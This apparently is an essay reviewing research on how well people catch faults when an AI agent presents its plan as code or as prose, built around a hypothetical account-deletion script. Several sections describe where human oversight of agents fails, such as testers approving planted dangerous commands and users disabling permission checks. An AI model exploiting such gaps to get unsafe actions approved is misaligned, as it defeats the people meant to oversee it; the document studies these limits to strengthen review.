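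The researchers' system searched for small databases on which a model's candidate queries gave different results, and asked people to pick the correct result. Eleven university students with no SQL experience did this for 240 requests. The system combined their answers and made queries that disagreed with them less probable, without ruling any out. It chose the right query 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these requests also scored 75%. The experts' mistakes included mishandling empty values, much as the deletion script does, and returning only one person when several tied for youngest.

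These results depended on keeping the examples small. The students' databases averaged about eight records, while the sample databases that came with the requests averaged more than 33,000. Even so, the students picked the right result only 72% of the time, and some complained of tedious arithmetic. In 12% of cases, the correct query was not among the candidates, so no choice of example could have led to it.

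The head of accounts can judge a list of accounts to be deleted more easily than the loop that produced it, because they know the customers and don't need to know Python to read the list. But the list has 412 rows, which makes it much longer than the script, and few reviewers will read them all. Putting the 37 accounts without a login date first, and adding a column for what each customer pays, would make the problem hard to miss. Someone has to think of sorting the list that way, or at least of grouping the accounts by whatever looks unusual.

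A good prose account doesn't seem to replace this kind of evidence. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales staff accurate descriptions of an AI system's data analyses but hid the code. Participants often missed serious flaws, especially omissions, and some asked for concrete data, such as a chart of the forecasts. The study did not test whether such data would have helped them find the flaws.

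### How people check in practice

Most people who check a model's code run it, but many don't seem to do much more. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 usable accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described a task they had done with an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher mentioned running the code. Only 22.5% mentioned inspecting the output, 19.4% reading the code, 7.5% comparing the output with an earlier result and 2.8% using a set of tests. People may have left out some of what they did. But the deletion script would pass the most common check, running the code, because it runs without an error. The researchers' confidence in their judgment wasn't reliably related to how they had checked the code, and depended more on their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

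Beginners also call examples useful more often than they report using them. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of beginners reading AI-written code, all the participants said the example inputs and outputs were useful, but only five mentioned using them to trace what the code did, and three mentioned making up their own.

Making output easier to see may help people judge code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 17 participants judged a model's suggestions in a code editor. For eight of them, the editor continuously displayed the values each line produced, while the other nine had to run the code themselves. All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly occurred among those nine, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

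Three of the failures involved a program that was meant to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. One participant never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example provided and accepted its answer. Two pairs were tied in that example, but the final output showed only one, and neither participant noticed the tie. One of them had also relied on an incorrect comment in the code that the program settled ties alphabetically.

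## How well do programmers catch faults when the plan is code?

Even with good automatic checks, someone has to read the script, at least to catch faults nobody thought to check for. Critics of code plans object that this is hard even for programmers, because code is long and dense. The account-deletion plan seems to support them. It takes 13 words in prose but 12 lines as a script, and a reviewer who skims over `or VERY_OLD` misses the decision that deletes the accounts of 37 paying customers.

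### Reading a program

People can usually read a prose plan from beginning to end, but they often have to read a script out of order. To find out what the deletion script does to a customer with no login date, a reviewer starts at the line that fetches the date, goes back up to see what `VERY_OLD` stands for, and returns to the comparison. They then go up again to see how the script calculates `CUTOFF` before reaching the warning and the deletion. They have to trace the script again for a customer who logged in last week, because the `if` sends that customer down a different path. Each further condition can double the number of paths, so a script with ten independent conditions has up to 1,024.

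Eye-tracking studies show programmers jumping around in code. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) describes earlier work in which programmers at every level of experience fixed their eyes on code more often than other participants did on simple prose. According to the review in *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), novices tend to read code line by line, while experts move around to follow the program's flow or test a guess about what it does. A replication described in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) traced this difference mainly to the order in which the programs' lines ran, so it may depend more on the program than on the programmer.

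The reader also has to keep track of values. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) found that people could hold about seven variables and their values in mind at once. When they did arithmetic with those values, most of their errors came from recalling another variable's value. Some people looked up each value only when they needed it, which led to more memory errors than working through a simple program in order. The deletion script has only five variables, and a reviewer can make notes, but a script of a few hundred lines will have far more values than anyone can remember.

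Brain imaging suggests that understanding code is more like solving problems than reading sentences. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 people who knew Python for *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020). During the scans, the participants predicted the results of short programs, some shown as code and others as sentences describing the same operations.

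The researchers used the sentences to separate two kinds of mental work, understanding code and simulating it. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study for computer scientists, gives the example `x=10+20`. Understanding the line means knowing that `x` stores the sum of 10 and 20, and simulating it means working out that `x` is 30. Both the code and the sentences required simulation, so any extra brain activity for code should come from understanding the notation.

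Code produced a stronger response than sentences in the multiple demand system, a network of brain regions people use for many difficult tasks, such as reasoning and holding things in memory. Language regions responded much less to code than to sentences. In a second experiment, 19 people read programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for children, and their language regions responded no more strongly than they did to nonsense words. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned programmers with an average of 11 years' experience and found that reading code used some of the same regions as formal logic (*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*).

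These findings suggest that fluency in reading prose helps little with code. They don't show that code is harder to judge than prose, since a stronger brain response doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. The programs in Ivanova and colleagues' Python experiment were very short, with at most one loop or condition, yet participants who knew Python got 15% of the code problems wrong. Most of them had only a few years' experience. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes another imaging study in which the brains of more expert programmers processed code more like ordinary language, so practice may narrow the difference.

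Predicting an output is only part of a reviewer's job. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined 95 experiments and found no agreed definition of comprehension. Researchers usually defined it implicitly by what they measured, such as correct answers about a function or the time taken to find a bug. A person can answer questions about a function correctly without noticing that a plan does something its owner would not want.

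### Faults that reviewers find and miss

The newest studies of people reviewing AI-written code mostly did not measure how many faults the reviewers found. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. Apart from correctness, they favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. Both fixes had already passed the relevant tests, and the researchers recorded which one people preferred, so the results are weak evidence of whether the reviewers would have noticed a defect.

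In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Labels marked some passages as AI-written, although people had written all the code. Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds more on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%.

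Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Closer reading normally shortens eye movements, but theirs were the same length as before. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) offers indirect evidence about what human reviewers miss. It tested AI reviewers on real bugs from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others review before accepting them. The researchers chose the bugs so that human reviewers had caught half of them before accepting the change, and people had discovered the other half only afterwards. The benchmark's 50% success rate for humans therefore doesn't measure how well people catch bugs. But the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, included 64.2%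 of the bugs that human reviewers had missed among its top five findings, so most of those bugs could have been found during review.

The clearest figures on planted faults come from an older experiment with ordinary code. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers had planted one fault in the first file and another in the last without telling the participants, and swapped the two files for about half of them.

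One was a boundary fault that gave a 10% discount only to customers at membership levels 3 and 4, although according to a comment in the code, level 2 should get it too. The other was a missing `break`, a command that ends one case in a list of alternatives, so the program added the default shipping charge to the British one.

| Planted fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
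|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary for the discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the boundary fault was statistically significant. Overall, about half of the 106 participants found each fault, and 30 found neither, even though the boundary fault was a direct contradiction between a comment and the code a few lines below it.

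Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters believed that a fault's position had not affected whether they found it. Fregnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from open-source Java projects, where reviewers left fewer comments on files that came later, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines.

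People who spent longer on the whole review or had more programming experience were no more likely to find either fault. Time spent on the faulty lines may matter more. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But looking longer may not have helped them find the bugs, because people who already suspect a fault will keep looking at it.

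The size of a change also affects how well reviewers do, although good figures are scarce. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes an experiment in which reviewers performed worse on larger and more complex changes. Reviewers who could hold more in memory were better at finding faults spread over several places. The mistake about customers who never log in is this kind of fault, because the default date, the comparison and the deletion are on separate lines of the script.

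These results support the objection to long code plans, but they don't show that prose would do better. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention declined or their memory reached its limit as they read. Psychologists first observed such effects with lists of words, so readers would probably miss more faults near the end of a long prose plan too. None of these experiments compared how many faults programmers found in the same plan written as code and as prose.

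Reviewing a code plan also differs from reviewing software that a company means to keep. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found were about maintainability. Maintainability hardly matters in a script that will run once, and a reviewer who looks for untidy code out of habit may pay too little attention to what the script will do to the accounts. Some code may get no human review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, though people may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.

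### Approving one command after another

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions used single commands. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a plainly dangerous command, but only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

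Of the 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it and the rest approved it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt because they have approved so many harmless ones. But it may partly reflect who the testers were. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Habituation over a session also can't explain the whole result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little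 to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful.

The testers had only one command to assess, so length is not a good explanation either. People can miss an obvious danger in very short code if they are thinking about something else. A code plan avoids some of this problem by replacing dozens of interruptions with a single decision. However, the reviewer has more to read at once, and the advantage will fade if the agent asks them to approve a new script every few minutes.

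Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, its customers approve 97% of prompts for individual commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. It found that 62% of users had either switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips the checks.

The contrast between 3% and 39% is the closest thing to field data on how people respond to code and to prose from an agent. A command is code. Anthropic doesn't specify the form of the plans, but those from Claude Code's ordinary plan mode in Felder and colleagues' study were in prose. The figures suggest that people don't approve whatever an agent shows them and are willing to stop it when it asks about a whole task, but they don't show that prose helped anyone find a fault.

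The right rejection rate is unknown. Anthropic accepts that most command prompts probably concern safe, routine actions. If only one command in a hundred is harmful, a careful user should approve about 99% of them, which is more than users do now. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design or have just thought of another requirement. Rejecting a plan for these reasons is easier before the work starts than partway through.

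A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one action, whether it appears in a prompt or in a plan, and that each objection is independent of the others. The chance that they object to at least one of 16 actions is then:

*1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39*

The calculation assumes that objections to different actions are independent, which real objections are not, and nobody has reported how many actions these plans contained. But it shows that users could reject 39% of plans without examining each action any more closely than they do in a command prompt.

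Command prompts also appear more often than plans. According to Anthropic, developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to command prompts, and plans presumably come up much less often. If Claude Code presented its plans as short scripts, but no more often than it presents plans now, users might reject just as many. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the contrast, since it published the figures to justify replacing most command prompts with an automated check. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that people approve dangerous actions, but it included no prose plans for comparison.

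### When the script is the shorter text

Defenders of code can also question the comparison between 13 words and 12 lines. The sentence is short because it leaves most of the decisions to the agent. A prose plan that settled the same questions as the deletion script would look something like this:

> Go through every account, paid or free. Take the date of the last login, or 1 January 1970 if there is none. If that date is more than 365 days before the start of the run, send the inactivity warning, delete the account at once and add one to a count. At the end, print the count.

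This takes 57 words, and a programmer would probably find it no easier to check than the script. The script's indentation shows at a glance which actions depend on the condition, while a reader of the paragraph has to work this out from the grammar. Similarly, in experiments by Ivanova and colleagues, participants generally took longer to answer sentence problems than the matching code problems. This suggests that prose loses much of its advantage once it has to be as exact as code. However, the participants knew the programming language, and the problems were small exercises in arithmetic, text handling or animation, so the result may not hold for a whole plan.

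Convention also helps programmers. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, cite estimates that Java code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English text. They argue that programmers choose familiar forms so that others can read their code easily. Most would write `i = i+1` rather than `i = 1+i`, although both give the same result. In an experiment, people preferred the more common forms. An experienced reviewer can recognise a standard loop without working through each part of it.

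Good names also help, and short comments can too. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional developers found a defect faster when the names in the code were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy gave 56 people exercises on a supermarket chain's trading software. Half the participants saw comments that named the standard algorithms in the code and linked to an explanation. That group's median score was about 23% higher, and they took no longer.

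However, familiar forms and clear names also encourage readers to skip the details. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, reports that small changes to the start or end of a standard loop lead people to make many more mistakes about what it does. He also describes a study that showed readers six functions from real software, some with the original names and others with only letters such as a, b and c. All the mistakes came from readers who had the original names, which the programmers who wrote the functions presumably thought were clear.

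The deletion script could have the same problem. An agent could move the rule about login dates into a separate function and shorten the plan to three lines:

```
for account in accounts.inactive(days=365):
    mail.send(account.email, "inactivity_warning")
    accounts.delete(account.id)
```

This is nearly as short as the original sentence, and it makes the missing month between the warning and the deletion hard to overlook. But `or VERY_OLD` is now out of sight inside the function `inactive`. A reviewer who doesn't open that function and read the rule knows no more about which customers will lose their accounts than someone who read the word "inactive" in the prose plan.

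## What can a reviewer who does not program make of a plan in code or in prose?

The head of accounts at the company with the deletion plan may know that some paying customers never log in, but can't read Python. Translating the script into English should solve this if unfamiliar notation is what stops people from judging a plan, but it will help much less if the hard part is working out what the plan could lead to.

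### Formal rules translated into English

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of translation with rules for a team of robots. They asked 62 adults whether a set of rules would guarantee that the blue team won a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at particular times. For example, `G[0,10]` means "at every moment from step 0 to step 10", and `F[0,10]` means "at some moment" in that period.

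An invented example for a simpler game shows what the task involves. Suppose a robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red robot on the way. Its rules are:

```
F[0,30](robot is at the goal)  AND  G[0,10](distance to nearest red robot > 1)
```

In English, they would read:

> At some moment in the first 30 steps, the robot is at the goal. At every moment in the first 10 steps, the robot is more than one space from any red robot.

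The two conditions don't guarantee a win, because the second lapses after step 10. A robot that brushes past a red one at step 15 and reaches the goal at step 20 has obeyed both and lost. Changing the 10 to 30 would close the gap. The English version contains everything a reader needs to discover this, but the conditions sound right and it is easy to picture a robot obeying them and winning, so the reader still has to look for a way to lose.

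Participants in the experiment first received an explanation of the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, with the rules shown as formulas, as English text or as decision trees. The English text put each condition on its own line and used indentation to show how the conditions were related. Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy them, or that some plan could satisfy them and still lose. They earned money for each correct answer.

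The 62 participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%. The form of presentation made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). People with greater familiarity tended to score somewhat better, but these 13 were about as confident when wrong as when right.

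Participants usually answered correctly when the rules guaranteed a win, but usually got the answer wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader could make the same mistake with "Warn customers who have been inactive for a year, then delete their accounts" by picturing an agent that waits a month after the warning, and not checking whether the plan also allows it to delete the accounts immediately.

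This makes the experiment more relevant to prose plans than to code plans. Like the robot rules, a prose plan permits many courses of action, and a reviewer has to consider the bad ones as well as the one that comes to mind. A script does one thing with a given database, but its reviewer has to imagine what the database might contain.

Older experiments with another formal notation, Z, also suggest that learning the symbols is easier than reasoning with them. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students on a specification course correctly interpreted symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In other experiments, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world.

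Two features of the robot experiment limit what the 45% shows. The English was a literal translation of the formulas, quite different from what a person would write to explain the rules to a colleague. The game was also new to everyone, whereas a head of accounts has years of experience with the company's customers. The experiment still undermines the assumption that people can judge formal rules as soon as someone has put the symbols into words.

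Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. One formula from this literature includes the condition that `z` stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Anyone can read that aloud in English, but they need to know what `z` measures to tell whether it is a good idea. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logics "compact and interpretable", yet it proposes a method for users who know what they want but can't write it in that notation, and who judge example runs instead.

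### Working through examples

In a later study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried to make people engage more closely with the rules. They recruited 55 adults, most of them from the general public, for the simpler game described above. Each person judged ten rule sets and chose between two answers for each, so guessing would give 50%.

Two of the three groups had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They could approve a rule set only after drawing three routes that obeyed the rules and won, and reject it only after drawing one that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of these groups, software checked the routes and rejected any that broke the rules.

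| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without a check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In the group without a check, about a third of the routes broke the rules, so some people had misread the rules. But misreading doesn't explain all the wrong answers. When the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than people who correctly rejected them to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but concluded from three winning routes that no losing route existed.

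This experiment did not clearly reproduce the tendency to approve. Participants were about as accurate on bad rule sets as on good ones, perhaps because the approval procedure or the choice of answers was different. Overall accuracy was low again, and neither formal training nor a scientific background significantly affected it.

One participant used a better method than the procedure required, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and asking whether the rules would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. The head of accounts could similarly ask how an agent could obey the sentence in the deletion plan and still drive away the company's best customers. They could think of one way, deleting an account moments after the warning, without knowing Python.

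### Accurate accounts of code

A literal translation of a formula may be an unfair test of prose. In their study of marketing and sales staff, cited earlier for its participants' wish to see concrete data, Virk and Liu gave people something closer to what a company might show a manager. None of the participants had professional experience in programming or data science, but all used marketing data at work at least monthly.

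An AI system had written and run code to analyse 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. Participants saw a prose account of its methods and results for each of eight tasks, but never the code. The researchers had checked every account against the code and corrected it where necessary. To encourage scepticism, they added a highlighted warning to each task that the AI often made mistakes, required participants to restate its method in their own words, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8.

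Ten people took part in the first round. No flaw was obvious to all of them, many were noticed by only one person, and some serious ones were missed by everyone. In one task, the system looked for the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only values already in the data, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody noticed this, though considering a bigger budget requires no knowledge of statistics. In another task, the system tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed that too.

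Of the flaws participants did identify, 72% involved technical content, so difficulty with technical material alone does not explain the flaws they missed. Virk and Liu conclude that people had trouble applying their marketing knowledge, or ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants also tended to discuss a method in general terms instead of examining each step. One marketing associate approved of "pitting two models against each other" as a productive idea. In the account, the better model had a mean squared error of about 134 million, from which a manager could tell little about how far off the sales forecasts might be.

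In a second round with 18 new people, the researchers divided each account into separate steps. Half the accounts each person saw also offered two alternatives to every decision. The effect was clearest in a task where the system was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000.

| How participants saw the account | Noticed that the system tried only one price |
|---|---|
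| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps probably make a single odd decision easier to notice, but the groups were small. If the format made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 about one time in seven. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as other ways to measure error, and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps being shown any choice made them more critical.

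An accurate English description of the deletion script has the same problem. The head of accounts can understand every word of "or 1 January 1970 if there is none", but a phrase about dates gives them no particular reason to think of the paying customers who connect through software.

A faithful prose account therefore doesn't by itself make a non-programmer an adequate reviewer. The readers in this study missed flaws even though the accounts were about as faithful as explanations get. Nobody showed them the code, so we don't know whether they would have done better with it. Programmers miss flaws too, and about half of the mostly professional developers in the Java experiment missed each planted fault. The analyses that the non-programmers reviewed also involved statistics, and a plan to send emails and delete accounts may be easier to judge.

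### Where English did help

Some experiments show a large advantage for English over formal notation. They used Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which has a fixed grammar and vocabulary. An ACE sentence looks like ordinary prose, but a computer can translate it into logic in only one way, so its meaning is fixed.

Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, compared ACE with two formal languages that programmers had used to describe and search code, Prolog and SOUL. Here is the same statement in ACE and in Prolog:

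```
Every component that uses a legacy-component is a core-component.

is_core_component(x) :- is_component(x), is_legacy_component(y), uses(x,y).
```

Participants had up to ten minutes to learn each language, then up to six minutes to decide whether ten statements were true of a simple diagram. On average, they classified 9 of the 10 statements correctly with ACE, 7.1 with Prolog and 6.1 with SOUL. Random guessing would average 5 correct. Learning and testing together took about 9 minutes for ACE and about 12 for each of the others.

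All 20 participants were students or graduates in software engineering, so this result alone is weak evidence of how a head of accounts would do. But Kuhn and Bergel also report an earlier experiment with 64 students and graduates who had no higher education in computing or logic. Under a strict time limit, they classified more than 90% of the ACE statements correctly. They understood ACE better than a comparable logic language, learned it faster and preferred it.

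Notation is therefore an obstacle for at least some tasks. The robot rules most likely gave a different result because readers had a different task. In the ACE experiments, they compared one sentence with one diagram, whereas in the robot experiments they had to imagine every route the rules allowed and decide whether any would lose. English makes it easier to understand what a rule requires, which is enough for the diagram task but only the first step in the robot task. The wording may also have mattered, since ACE sentences read more naturally than a formula translated piece by piece.

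A reviewer has to understand a plan's rules and also know which customers they affect. Suppose the deletion plan included the sentence "Every account that has no login date is inactive." The head of accounts could understand this without help, and the questionable decision is much more explicit than in `or VERY_OLD`. They might well ask which accounts have no login date. But they would still have to connect the rule with the right customers, and nobody in the ACE experiments had to supply that kind of missing fact.

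Controlled English also becomes hard to read when the rules are complicated. While documenting a real program, Kuhn and Bergel found that their questions filled up with nested clauses beginning with "that", so they defined shorter phrases, such as "method of", to replace them. This makes each sentence easier to read but moves part of its meaning into a separate definition, just as an agent can shorten the deletion script by moving the login rule into a function called `inactive`. They also found that they could name a purpose in ACE, such as better performance, but could not fully express one. Ordinary prose is still better for a reader who wants to know why the company is deleting accounts at all.

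### Ordinary users and prose plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans that an agent was about to carry out for someone, which robot rules and statements about diagrams are not. Its participants were 248 people from a general crowdsourcing site. An agent based on GPT-3.5, now an old model, wrote numbered prose plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers had chosen three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. They did not measure programming skill, but nothing about the recruitment favoured programmers.

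Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The figures below come from the 63 people who could not edit the plans or intervene while the agent worked, so they all judged the same texts.

| Task | Quality of the plan | Trusted the plan | Agent's result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
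| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Everyone could read the plans, but on average 86% trusted the flawed ones and 87% trusted the sound ones, so trust hardly depended on quality. He and colleagues think the plans' plausibility misled people, because even the flawed ones had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

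The currency task shows that a plausible plan may not reveal an error. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in the same main step, but the system could turn each main step into only one action, so it left one out. A reader who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. The tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step, but participants had to remember and apply it. In this sense, the numbered prose had its own notation, which was easy to overlook because the words were familiar.

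The Japan plan failed for another reason. It was sound, but the agent often chose a suggested itinerary that didn't match the request. The people who trusted the plan had judged its text correctly but still expected the wrong result. Across the study, the agent went wrong in about a third of the cases where it had a fully adequate plan, mainly by supplying wrong details or failing to produce a valid action. Some of these mistakes reflect the weakness of an old model. But no reviewer could have found them in the plan, because the agent made them while carrying it out.

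Allowing people to edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing improved the currency plan, and the agent completed that task correctly for 10% to 13% of these participants, compared with 0% without editing. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. For the alarms, the success rate was 89% to 95% when people left the plan alone and 75% to 82% when they could change it. Averaged over the six tasks, plans were slightly worse after people had a chance to edit them.

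This study still gives some support to prose plans. More than 80% of the comments were favourable, and one participant liked how the numbered steps made sense of the task. People who had never seen the system before could follow its plans and change them, which most of them could not have done with a script. One did complain that the plans were "far, far too detailed", so prose can also be too long. But participants couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one, which is what a company relies on them to do when it asks for their approval.

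None of these experiments gave people who don't program the same plan in code and in prose. Most of them would presumably have understood less of the code. They might also have been less willing to approve it, because they wouldn't have felt that they understood it. It is unclear whether they would have asked for help or clicked "approve" anyway.

### Rules for computers and for the public

Law has a similar problem when computers apply it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) discusses a European rule on lorry drivers' hours that digital recording devices help to enforce. If lawmakers write such a rule in ordinary language, programmers have to settle its ambiguities, and different programmers may settle them differently. Most of the people who have to obey the rule can't understand it if it is written in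 a formal language.

Guintchev and colleagues assess both options against the principle of legal certainty, which requires that people can foresee the legal consequences of their actions, but recommend neither. Like "inactive for a year", the terms in their example, such as "driving time", look clear but cause difficulty when someone has to calculate with them, even though the regulation defines them explicitly.

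In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that issuers of asset-backed securities give the public Python source code in addition to the written description of how investors are paid (SEC, 2010). These securities pay investors out of a pool of loans, such as mortgages. The code, filed with the prospectus, would contain the rules, known as a waterfall, that determine who receives how much and in what order.

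Under the SEC's proposal, investors could have used the program without being able to read Python. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Proposes Waterfall Computer Program for ABS issues* explained that they could download and run it, which the SEC hoped would make a thorough analysis easier. Financial Cryptography's *When the Python meets the Mongoose* (2010) quotes a further requirement that users be able to enter their own assumptions, for example about future interest rates. An investor who couldn't program could therefore have asked what would happen to the payments if rates rose, and judged the answer instead of the code.

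The software company ActiveState wrote to the SEC in support of using Python, but the law firm Kirkland & Ellis opposed the requirement. In *Taking the Plunge* (2010), the firm warned of substantial difficulty, significant cost and "unsettling potential liability" for issuers. Such liability could plausibly arise if a program calculated a different payment from the one investors expected after reading the prospectus. Anyone who ran the program could discover the difference, whereas an ambiguity in the written description might go unnoticed until a payment was due.

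## How often do reviewers rely on a model's summary of the code?

A reviewer who finds the deletion script hard to follow can ask a model to explain it or read any explanation the agent supplied. The agent might summarize the script as "Emails a warning to every customer who has not logged in for a year, deletes the account and reports the total." A reviewer who reads only that summary is judging prose, even though the plan is code.

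Reviewers can rely on a summary in several ways, though. One might use it as a guide, learning from it that the script deletes accounts and then reading the script with special attention to the lines that pick them. Another might read the summary in place of some of the code, checking the lines that send the warning and delete the account but accepting the agent's description of who counts as inactive, and so never see `or VERY_OLD`. A third might read only the summary before approving the script.

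A reviewer who uses a summary as a guide loses nothing, because they still read the code. If they approve the script from the summary alone, it will still run as written and a machine can still check it, but no person has judged the code itself. A survey respondent who reports using AI "to understand the code" could be doing either.

### Reviewers at one software company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they also surveyed 2,590 other developers there. AI was already a normal part of reviewing at the company, and 82% of those surveyed had used it in their own reviews. The researchers put most survey questions to only part of the sample.

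| What respondents reported | Share | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to understand a change and guide their review | 79% | 996 |
| Used AI to decide which parts of a change to concentrate on | 25% | 996 |
| Let AI post its review comments automatically, without edits | 23% | 996 |
| Checked whether AI-generated comments were valid or relevant | 89% | 1,202 |
| Used AI-generated comments to understand a change or direct their attention | 57% | 1,202 |
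| Mostly ignored AI-generated comments | 4% | 1,202 |

The 79% and 57% figures mainly measure the use of AI as a guide. In the interviews, developers described asking a model for a summary, a line-by-line walkthrough, or answers to specific questions about a change. They did this more often when the code was unfamiliar or the change was large or complex, which is also when an explanation is hardest to check. The survey answers don't distinguish people who read the explanation and then the code from people who read only the explanation.

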